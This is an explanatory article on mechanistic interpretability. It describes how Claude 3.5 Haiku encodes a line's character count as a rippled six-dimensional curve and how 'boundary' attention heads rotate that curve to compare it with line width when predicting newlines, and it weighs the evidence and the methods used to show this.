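# Attention heads that compare numerical quantities by rotating a representation

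## Attention heads, line breaking and the tools used to study them

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information from one place in the text to another. Large models have many attention heads, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have worked out what some of them do.

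Some attention heads compare two quantities. The model represents each quantity as a curve, with a point for every value it can take, and the head applies a learned linear map that rotates one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. The head then responds strongly when the two quantities differ by about that offset. The best-documented case is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads in this model, which they named boundary heads, that compare the number of characters already on a line of text with the number the line can hold.

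### What an attention head computes

A transformer receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each integer and does all its later computation on vectors.

At every token position the model keeps one running vector. Each layer reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream, and most later work uses their name. If $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

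$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{outputs of the layer's attention heads} + \text{output of its MLP}.$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Only the heads carry anything between positions.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until a later layer subtracts it. According to Elhage and colleagues, the vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore keep different information in different subspaces, or sets of directions, within the same vector.

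A head at position $t$ begins by scoring position $t$ itself and every position before it. It multiplies the residual stream at $t$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the residual stream at each candidate position $j$ by a second matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the head's dimension $d_h$:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad q_t = W_Q x_t, \quad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

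The dot product is large when query and key point the same way, near zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{s_{t,m}}}.$$

The exponential amplifies differences in score, so a position that scores 3 higher than another receives about 20 times its weight. Because the weights must sum to one, a head distributes all of its attention even when no position is a good match.

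Finally the head takes a weighted average of "values", which are the attended vectors after multiplication by a third matrix $W_V$, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, W_V x_j.$$

(These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer that analysts mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

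$W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter the score only through their product, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ enter the output only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguished where a head reads, which depends on the query and key weights, from what information it moves, which depends on the value and output weights. Most analyses of attention now start from this distinction. The query and key weights make up the QK map, and the value and output weights make up the OV map, though many papers say "circuit" instead of "map".

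The distinction between the QK and OV maps matters especially for comparison, because only the attention score multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is just a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to. A head that compares quantities stored at two different tokens must therefore do so in its QK map. The result of the comparison raises or lowers the attention between them, and the OV map converts that into output that later layers can use.

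Attention weights are easy to inspect because one can plot them over the text. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK side as already legible for this reason. It describes the OV side as opaque because the vectors it moves have no coordinates that a person could name. But Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the weights alone ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head may attend heavily to a position and take almost nothing from it.

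### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models train on, such as source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings, has a maximum line width. To predict such text well, a model has to predict newlines in the right places. However, its input is only a list of integers representing tokens, without character counts, and the line width usually isn't stated in the document.

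Whether to break the line depends on four quantities. The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The line width is the number of characters at which the document wraps its lines, which the model has to infer from earlier lines. The characters remaining are the line width minus the character count. The fourth quantity is the length of the next word, which depends on what that word will be.

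Gurnee and colleagues work mostly with one prompt, a sentence about engineers choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line must break before it. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

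Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in the archival edition of the same paper, include a version of this prompt in which the atomic number is 50, so the metal is tin. The word "tin" fits, bringing the line to 46 characters, whereas "aluminum" would bring it to 51 even without the full stop. The character count at "called" is 42 in both versions, and the available information about line width is also the same, so a rule based on position alone could not get both prompts right.

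The line width may not be exactly 50 characters. Each finished line gives a lower bound on the width, because its last word fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. The first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would have made 53. The second line has 47 and gives looser bounds, so these two lines alone allow any width from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit, so a newline is more likely but not certain. Gurnee and colleagues studied only how Haiku makes approximate use of the lengths of earlier lines, not how close it comes to the best possible inference from such bounds.

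One prompt is not enough to measure a representation, so the researchers also built a synthetic dataset. They took varied prose, removed all the newlines, and put new ones in at the last word boundary that kept each line within $k$ characters, for 28 widths ($k = 15, 20, \ldots, 150$). At $k = 40$, the Gettysburg Address begins with a line of 34 characters ("Four score and seven years ago our"), because adding "fathers" would make it 42, and the next line fills all 40. Because the researchers know the true count and the true width at every token, they can average over thousands of tokens that share a value.

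Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on 200 prose sequences at widths from 20 to 140 in steps of 20. At every width, by the third line of a passage, the model predicts newlines in the correct places with high probability. Even with perfect counting, it would make some errors because it can be wrong about which word comes next.

Much smaller models can also predict line breaks. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the separate skills that make up a language model's ability. They used the smallest model in the open Pythia family, which has 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside its embedding tables. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the error on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar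 gradients, assuming that the model uses the same internal machinery to predict them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that one of the clusters shown in the paper consists of newlines in fixed-width text.

Michaud and colleagues set their algorithm to produce 400 clusters, and the line-breaking cluster was one of them. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as one of the "top 400", which makes this sound more like a ranking than it is. Michaud and colleagues also call their method preliminary, and say that the clusters give examples of skills without explaining how the model performs them. The finding does support the view that line breaking is common enough in training text for a tiny model to learn it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this is why the mechanism in Haiku was so clear, and they recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well. That seems a sensible way to choose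 a case study, but it makes line breaking a favourable case, so there is less reason to expect equally clear mechanisms behind tasks that are less natural for models.

### Reading activations and changing them

An activation is a vector the model computes while it processes a particular text. Features, probes and principal components are ways of reading activations. Researchers use ablation and patching to change activations and see how this affects the prediction.

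Features come from sparse dictionary learning. Researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very long learned list. Each direction is a feature, active in some kinds of context and inactive in others. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used for Haiku has 10 million features. The great advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. But the features are unlabeled, and guessing a label from a few example texts is risky. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after running them on the rewrapped prose. Even when a feature is reliably active at certain counts, this shows only a correlation. To find the mechanism, researchers use tools such as attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features affect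 one another on a given prompt.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a known quantity from a model's activations. One of the probes Gurnee and colleagues trained was a classifier with 150 outputs, one for each character count from 1 to 150. If a probe works on text outside its training data, the activations contain the information, but even perfect accuracy would not show that the model uses it.

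A good fit also doesn't reveal the form of the representation. A linear regression recovers the character count from Haiku's early layers very well, even though the counts lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Probes are also limited to what researchers think to look for. Some of the first probes in this project targeted a blend of token position and line width that Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they were of little use.

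Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In the line-breaking work, each vector is often the mean residual stream over all tokens with a given character count, from 1 to 150. If a few components capture nearly all the variance among these 150 means, the count takes up only a few dimensions, and plotting the means along the first three components gives some idea of its shape.

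Such plots may be more persuasive than they should be, because averages hide the scatter of individual tokens and three dimensions leave out any information in the later components. The subspace may also encode more than the count, since models represent more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions (known as superposition).

Ablation means removing a component or a subspace and measuring how much worse the model performs. To ablate a subspace, researchers set the part of the activation that lies in the chosen directions to zero. Gurnee and colleagues use ablation of a random subspace of the same size as a baseline. They measure the loss on newlines separately from the loss on all other tokens, since removing a subspace used for line breaking should raise the loss mainly on newlines.

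Patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The replacement may come from a run on a different text or from an average over many texts. To alter the character count at the end of the aluminum prompt, for instance, one subtracts the average vector for a count of 42 and adds the average vector for some other count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

If a smaller $c$ makes the newline less likely, the model's prediction depends on something in those vectors. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the intervention changes the model's behaviour in the direction the hypothesis predicted.

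Ferrando and colleagues review known faults in both kinds of intervention. Setting activations to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text, so the damage may come from the unusual state rather than the lost information. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing part, which can make an important head look dispensable. Ordinary patching measures the total effect of a change by every route through the rest of the network, so it can show that a quantity matters to the prediction without showing which heads read it or what they do with it.

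## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line

Two layers into the network, Haiku's residual stream holds a rough character count at every token. Early attention heads compute this count from the lengths of the tokens. Boundary heads later compare it with the line width, and how they can use it depends on how the model stores it. Gurnee and colleagues describe the stored count using sparse features, a low-dimensional curve and trained probes, which they treat as different views of the same object.

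### Ten features along the line

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two features were active on the last word, "called". One seemed to fire at character counts of 35 to 55 and the other at 45 to 65. The true count is 42, which is outside the second range, so these ranges are only approximate. To look for similar features, the researchers averaged the activation of every feature at each character count, and found ten whose averages varied strongly and smoothly with the count.

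Each of the ten features is active over its own stretch of the line. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so for most counts, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between their peaks. The stretches get wider further along the line, so the features mark small counts more finely than large ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location, and note that biological representations of number widen in a similar way.

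Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in all of them, including the gradual widening. This is evidence that the ten features reflect how Haiku represents the count, rather than the choice of dictionary. The researchers hypothesize that the start of the line anchors the pattern. Some of the features that track the count also carry information about the line width. Of three features that are all active from about 20 to 45 characters, one responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line.

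### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers suspected that the features were approximating a continuous curve because they overlap so regularly. For each of the 150 character counts, they averaged the residual stream vectors after layer 2 (counting from layer 0), then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The first six components account for 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix when plotted along the first three components, and a more complicated twist when plotted along the next three.

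This curve is the count manifold. The count alone determines a point's position on it, but the curve bends through six dimensions. When the researchers rebuilt each activation from only the ten features and averaged again, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

The 95% describes how the averages differ from one another, but individual tokens scatter around those averages. The probes give an idea of how much. The classifier with 150 outputs, trained on the residual stream after layer 1, has a root mean squared error of 5 characters. In the aluminum prompt, the next word is only 2 characters too long, so an error of 5 could easily reverse the answer. The estimate becomes more precise over the next few layers.

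### Why a good linear fit does not mean a straight line

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. This fit requires only one direction along which the activations advance roughly in step with the count. It would be just as good if the activations also curved in every other direction, so it doesn't establish that the model stores the count as a distance along a single direction.

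A half circle shows how little the fit rules out. Space the counts evenly around it, from $-90°$ to $+90°$, and keep only the height of each point, which is the sine of its angle. Regressing the count on this one coordinate gives

$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986,$$

although no part of a half circle is straight. The closeness to Haiku's 0.985 is a coincidence, since Haiku's curve is not a half circle, but it does mean that a value this high is compatible with a great deal of bending.

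In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near one another. In their embeddings of historical years, the position along each principal component rises and falls like a sine wave. Linear probes can still read off the year, because a weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. Each added higher-frequency wave makes the reading more precise.

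If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters, similar to that of the 150-way classifier.

### Ringing

In Haiku, the average activations for neighbouring counts have a high cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one and ranges from $-1$ to 1. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again, which could not happen if the averages lay along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing. They also find it among the weight vectors of the 150 probes and the directions of the ten features. The probes' responses show the same pattern. A probe trained to detect one count responds most strongly at that count and faintly again at counts some way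 off on either side.

The paper's explanation begins with an ideal arrangement in which the vector for each count is similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. Joining the counts into a circle avoids complications at the two ends. With $n$ counts, the similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $X$ whose entries depend only on distance, $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero. A model could achieve this arrangement exactly in $n$ dimensions. With only $k$ dimensions, the best least-squares approximation keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $X$ and their eigenvectors.

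Every row of $X$ is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. The similarity at distance $d$ is therefore a sum of cosines,

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1 \cos\frac{2\pi d}{n} + 2\lambda_2 \cos\frac{4\pi d}{n} + \dots\right),$$

in which the weights $\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues. The constant term takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two, one for its sine and one for its cosine. A narrow peak needs many waves, which reinforce one another at $d = 0$ and cancel everywhere else. Five dimensions have room for only the constant and the two slowest waves. If the peak was very narrow, the eigenvalues are almost equal, and after rescaling so that the similarity at zero distance is 1, what remains is

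$$f_5(d) = \frac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi d}{n} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi d}{n}\right).$$

For $n = 150$, this falls to zero at a distance of 30, reaches about $-0.25$ at 44, crosses zero again at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75, on the opposite side of the circle. The faster waves would have cancelled these ripples, but there were too few dimensions to include them.

In this idealised case, with an odd number of dimensions $k$, the similarity first reaches zero at a distance of $n/k$. For 150 counts, that distance is 30 characters with 5 dimensions, 10 with 15, and a single character only with all 150. More dimensions make nearby counts easier to tell apart, but they leave less space in the residual stream for everything else. Using 150 separate directions would also make the count fragile, because a vector that was off by one character would have zero similarity to the correct one.

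A single dimension also fails, because counts spaced evenly along one ray from the origin would need vectors of very different lengths. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a range poorly, and the normalisation step before each layer would remove most of the differences anyway by rescaling the vectors. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and differ in direction instead. Six dimensions are therefore a compromise that causes ringing.

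Gurnee and colleagues produced similar ripples without any matrix algebra. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, joined in a loop, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settle into a rippled curve. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction makes the curve bend and ripple more.

The researchers call such representations optimal, but their derivation proves only that truncation gives the closest $k$-dimensional match to a particular target, a narrow and uniform peak of similarity. It doesn't show that training pushes a model towards that target. There is decent evidence, though, that Haiku does something close to this truncation. Sine and cosine waves fitted to the count curve explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The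 researchers attribute this gap to the widening of the features, which the circular model leaves out. From layer 0 to layer 3, the peak of similarity also gets narrower and the ripples around it get higher, as one would expect from the derivation.

### Similar curves elsewhere

Researchers had seen similar curves before. In 2023 Adam Yedidia plotted the vectors that GPT-2 uses to mark token positions and found that they form a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described helical representations of numbers in language models that do addition. Modell and colleagues found rippled loops and curves for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century, several of which resemble the seam of a baseball. The simulation above settles into the same shape when its points have only three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also found it in Haiku's representations of row and column numbers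 in large tables.

Karkada and colleagues propose a common cause for many of these curves. In ordinary text, how often two months or two years appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. They prove that embeddings trained on statistics with this symmetry must vary as sine waves along their principal components. The slow waves produce loops, and the faster ones add ripples. The predicted curves match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry, including one that explains why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

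This theory applies less clearly to the character count. A model can learn the co-occurrence statistics of months and years directly because they are words, but a count of 42 characters appears nowhere in the text, so Haiku has to compute it. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, since a similarity that depends only on the distance between values breaks down into waves. But the count more plausibly has that similarity because the model needs to tell nearby values apart in limited space.

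### Could the curve be an artefact of principal component analysis?

The method of plotting may be the reason so many quantities produce the same kind of curve. Shinn made this case for neuroscience in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), and Dyer and Kording explain the problem in a commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). When measurements vary smoothly in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, principal component analysis returns components that oscillate, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting these components against one another gives attractive shapes that seem to need interpreting. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have nearly the same principal components.

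This follows from the same algebra that explains ringing. If nearby observations are similar and distant ones are not, the matrix of their similarities depends mainly on distance, and its leading eigenvectors are low-frequency waves. Any representation that gives similar vectors to nearby character counts, such as 41, 42 and 43, would therefore probably look wavy in a plot of its first three principal components.

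*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, lists two signs of a phantom oscillation, one that smoothness alone can produce: each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. In defense of its own plots, the study cites structure that smoothness would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons. Haiku's count curve has no such feature. It looks very much like what smoothness alone would produce, so the helix by itself is weak evidence of anything more.

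The ringing is better evidence than the plots, because measuring cosine similarity between probe weights or feature directions does not involve principal component analysis. Negative similarities would not prove much by themselves, since subtracting a common average from a set of vectors forces some of their similarities to be negative. But that subtraction does not explain why the similarities become positive again at larger distances. So the count vectors have this pattern of similarities even if the plots are misleading.

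### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses these six dimensions in two ways. In the ablation test, they removed the leading principal components of the 150 averages from a single early layer. Compared with the random baseline, this had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

They caution that, because of superposition, such an ablation may remove more than the count. They argue that this is less of a worry here because the count is active at almost every token. Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, so a subspace that is always in use is a poor place to store others. The result partly supports this, because if the subspace held much that mattered for ordinary words, the loss on those words should have risen too. The subspace could still hold other information relevant to newlines, such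 as the traces of line width in some of the count features.

In a more precise patching test, the researchers replaced the average for 42 characters with the averages for a range of other counts in turn. They did this in three adjacent early layers, on the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, "also" and "called". The graph had count features on both words, so they kept the counts consistent by setting the one at "also" 6 lower than the one at "called".

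Replacing only the part of the vector that lies in the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the line-breaking decision depends on information in the subspace, but it doesn't quite prove that this information is only the character count. A token 120 characters into a line is usually also many tokens into it, and in the synthetic dataset it can only come from a line at least 120 characters wide. The averages for high and low counts will therefore also reflect differences in token position and line width. Restricting the change to six dimensions doesn't fully separate these from the character count, because the dimensions come from the same averages.

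Together, the two tests answer the more damaging version of the objection about principal component analysis, that the six directions are a by-product of the method. If they were, removing them should have done no more harm than removing random directions, and replacing the vectors within them should have had little effect. However, neither test provides much evidence about the shape of the curve, because swapping one average for another would work for any arrangement of the 150 points that later layers had learned to use. The shape matters only if some component uses it, and the best evidence that one does is the linear map in the boundary heads, which shifts one count curve along another.

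### Do sparse features capture such curves?

Haiku's representation of the character count divides neatly into ten features, which may not be typical. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well sparse autoencoders, the standard networks for sparse dictionary learning, capture curved representations. It distinguishes two ways a dictionary could represent a curve. The dictionary could use a small fixed group of features, no more numerous than the dimensions the curve occupies, that are all available at every point and change strength smoothly along the curve. Or it could tile the curve with local features that each respond over a limited stretch.

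Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in its activations. None of these captured the curves compactly. For curves representing things like years, temperatures and days of the week, reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more features, and levelled off only when there were many more features than the curve needed dimensions. The features were mostly local but overlapped and duplicated one another, which the researchers call dilution. On the curve for years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

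By these definitions, Haiku's dictionary tiles the count curve. It uses ten features for six dimensions, with two or three active at a time, which is much tidier than what Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Part of the difference may come from selection, since Gurnee and colleagues looked specifically for features with smooth profiles and strong dependence on the count. The models, quantities and dictionaries also differ, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the features for some other quantity may not line up as neatly.

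Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. They consider strengthening a single feature less reliable because it tends to push the activation off the curve. If they are right, this is a reason to alter a count by replacing whole averages, as in the aluminum prompt, instead of strengthening or weakening individual count features.

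Finding such families is harder when the quantity is not known in advance. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping features, using three known curves with three features each. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not recover the families, but using statistics on which features are active together worked much better. With the best of these methods, they recovered the curves for temperature and colour in one of their autoencoders and found a new one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups. The character count did not require such a method, because researchers can count the characters in a line and sort the activations by that count.

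## How the first boundary head was found

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether a feature dictionary was worth the effort. They made little progress. They did not yet know to separate line width from character count, and they did not expect Haiku to represent the width only at newline tokens. Until a head copies it forward, the width is absent from the last word of the line, which is the natural place to look for a comparison. They also began with one-dimensional regressions, which don't reveal a curve.

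Patching could not correct these mistakes, because the researchers had to know which vector held a quantity before they could replace it. They made progress once they looked at an attribution graph.

### The graph and its dictionary

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version behind the line-breaking work. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the token embeddings, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An edge from feature $m$ to feature $n$ has the weight

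$$A_{m \to n} = f_m\, w_{m \to n},$$

where $f_m$ is the activity of the source and $w_{m \to n}$ is the direct effect of one unit of it on the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start from the predicted newline and trace the largest contributions backwards.

Ameisen and colleagues make these effects linear by holding the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

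The original graphs used features of the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists through five layers appears as five features. A crosscoder has one list for many layers and lets a feature point in a different direction in each. In the "weakly causal" kind used for Haiku, each feature reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones:

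$$\hat{x}_t^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_m f_m(t)\, v_m^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $f_m(t)$ is the activity of feature $m$ at position $t$, $v_m^{(\ell)}$ is its direction in layer $\ell$, and the sum runs over features that read from layer $\ell$ or earlier. A count feature from layer 1 can therefore remain the same node when a head reads it several layers later.

This makes the graphs much simpler, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal mechanism the graphs show probably differs from the one in the model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe another drawback in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. When the features come from the residual stream, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so the edges rely on gradients, which may hold only close to the prompt in question.

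### Explaining why a head attends

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph records that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended there. A head can only compare two tokens in its QK map, so the graph leaves out the comparison itself.

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap in two steps. They first work out which heads carry each edge. For an edge from feature $m$ at position $j$ to feature $n$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the share of a given head is

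$$f_m(j)\, f_n(t)\, \left(v_n^\top W_O W_V v_m\right) a_{t,j},$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight. They call this share the head loading.

One of their examples shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic features on the word "banana" feed the answer but do not explain the difference. However, different sets of heads carry the edge depending on whether the colour is right.

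Having found a head, they explain its attention score by QK attribution. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features and multiply out the score:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{m}\sum_{n} f_m(t)\, f_n(j)\; v_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, $m$ on the query side and $n$ on the key side. It is the product of their activities and a number that depends only on their directions and the head's weights. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest first.

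The features and numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Haiku. Suppose two features are active on the last word of a line: "about 40 characters so far", with an activity of 2, and "next word is a metal", with an activity of 1. Two more are active on the previous newline: "that line was about 50 characters long", with an activity of 1.5, and "this is a newline", with an activity of 1. The weights below already include the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

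| Query feature (last word) | Key feature (newline) | Activities | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 characters so far | Line was about 50 long | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| About 40 characters so far | This is a newline | 2 × 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Next word is a metal | Line was about 50 long | 1 × 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Next word is a metal | This is a newline | 1 × 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

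The score is 3.6, and most of it comes from the pair that combines a count with a width. Near the start of the line, the feature for 40 characters would be inactive and the score would be 0.2. If the other positions' scores stayed the same, the newline's attention weight relative to each of them would be about 30 times smaller.

How much attention the newline receives depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own score of 3.6. QK attribution explains the score at one position at a time, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. This is a limitation for boundary heads, because a head's attention has to go somewhere even when the line is far from full.

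### The clue in the aluminum prompt

In the graph for the aluminum prompt, several edges ran from the previous newline's features and embedding to features that predict a newline. Because these edges cross from one position to another, attention heads must carry them. QK attribution gave "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" as the top key feature and "the current character count is 35–50" as the top query feature. Both match the prompt, where the previous line has 47 characters and the count at "called" is 42.

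On its own, this pair is weak evidence of a comparison. The ranges are wide enough to include counts from 25 characters below the length of the previous line to 10 characters above it. The same pair could rank first if the head had only learned that medium-length lines tend to end after a medium number of characters. A head that compares the two quantities should match low counts with narrow widths and high counts with wide ones, at a roughly constant distance. A single prompt can't show this because it has only one count and one previous line.

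The researchers therefore used the rewrapped prose to sort out the features. Besides features for count and width, they found a family of boundary-detecting features, which respond to how close the current line is to the document's limit. The attention heads that activate these features are the boundary heads.

Using the dictionary, the researchers had identified two separate quantities, the positions that hold them, and a head that reads both. With this information, which the first attempt lacked, they could return to probes and use the right targets.

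### Passing probes through the QK map

They trained 150 probes for line width, one per value, to go with the 150 they had for character count. Each probe has a weight vector in the residual stream. Let $p_i$ be the vector for a count of $i$ and $r_k$ the vector for a width of $k$. The last word supplies the query and the newline supplies the key, so the researchers multiplied the count probes by the head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$, then compared every pair:

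$$C_{ik} = \cos\left(W_Q\, p_i,\; W_K\, r_k\right).$$

This gives a 150 by 150 grid of cosine similarities. A high value means the head's weights favour attention from a token with count $i$ to a newline with width $k$.

The researchers made the same grid without any QK map, to see how well the probes already matched in the residual stream, and again with a random head from the same layer. In the boundary head, counts line up closely with slightly larger widths, while the random head shows almost no structure. The random head is a necessary control because both sets of probes lie along smooth curves and a linear map keeps a smooth curve smooth, so any head might have shown some regular pattern.

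Researchers used the graph to choose the head before passing probes through it, so they did not find the close match by searching hundreds of heads for the best result. The check also covers the whole range of counts and widths, and it doesn't use the feature dictionary or any particular prompt. It is much better evidence of a general comparison than the original feature pair is.

It still has weaknesses. The published control is a single head, and a stricter one would include every head in the layer, especially any that attend to newlines for other reasons. A probe's weight vector is a direction that distinguishes values, and it may differ from the vector that Haiku stores. This is less of a worry for the character count, because the probes and the average activations have similar patterns of cosine similarity. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so even perfect alignment does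 not show how much of the head's attention score comes from the counts.

A newer method might find such structure more directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the query-key space into a few interpretable low-rank components. A head gives a high attention score when a query and key align within one of these components. The method could suit a boundary head, where many feature pairs reflect one relation between two curves.

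Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have to try the search on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduces a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Two months later, Kamath and colleagues still hoped that others would add attention to it. They point out that rotary positional embeddings, which many models use, make the query and key maps depend on token position. Anyone repeating the probe check on such a model would have to account for this, particularly because the distance back to the newline grows with the character count.

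### Ablating a head and ablating a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues do not report ablating an individual boundary head, either in the original paper or in the archival edition with its appendices. They ablate subspaces, one for the character count and another for the characters remaining. This removes the information regardless of which components wrote it or would have read it, whereas ablating a head would remove all of that head's output and nothing else. The published results are good evidence that Haiku needs both quantities to predict newlines, but they do not measure how much it relies on the head from the graph.

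Ablating that head would provide the missing measurement. If the loss rose on newlines and hardly changed elsewhere, the head would clearly matter for line breaking. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because Haiku has several boundary heads and later heads may compensate for a missing one. Kamath and colleagues suspect they saw this kind of compensation when they tried to stop Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt. They had to change the inputs to roughly 3–10% of the heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. A higher loss on ordinary words would also be ambiguous, because one head can do unrelated jobs, as Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* for a head that helps compute line width.

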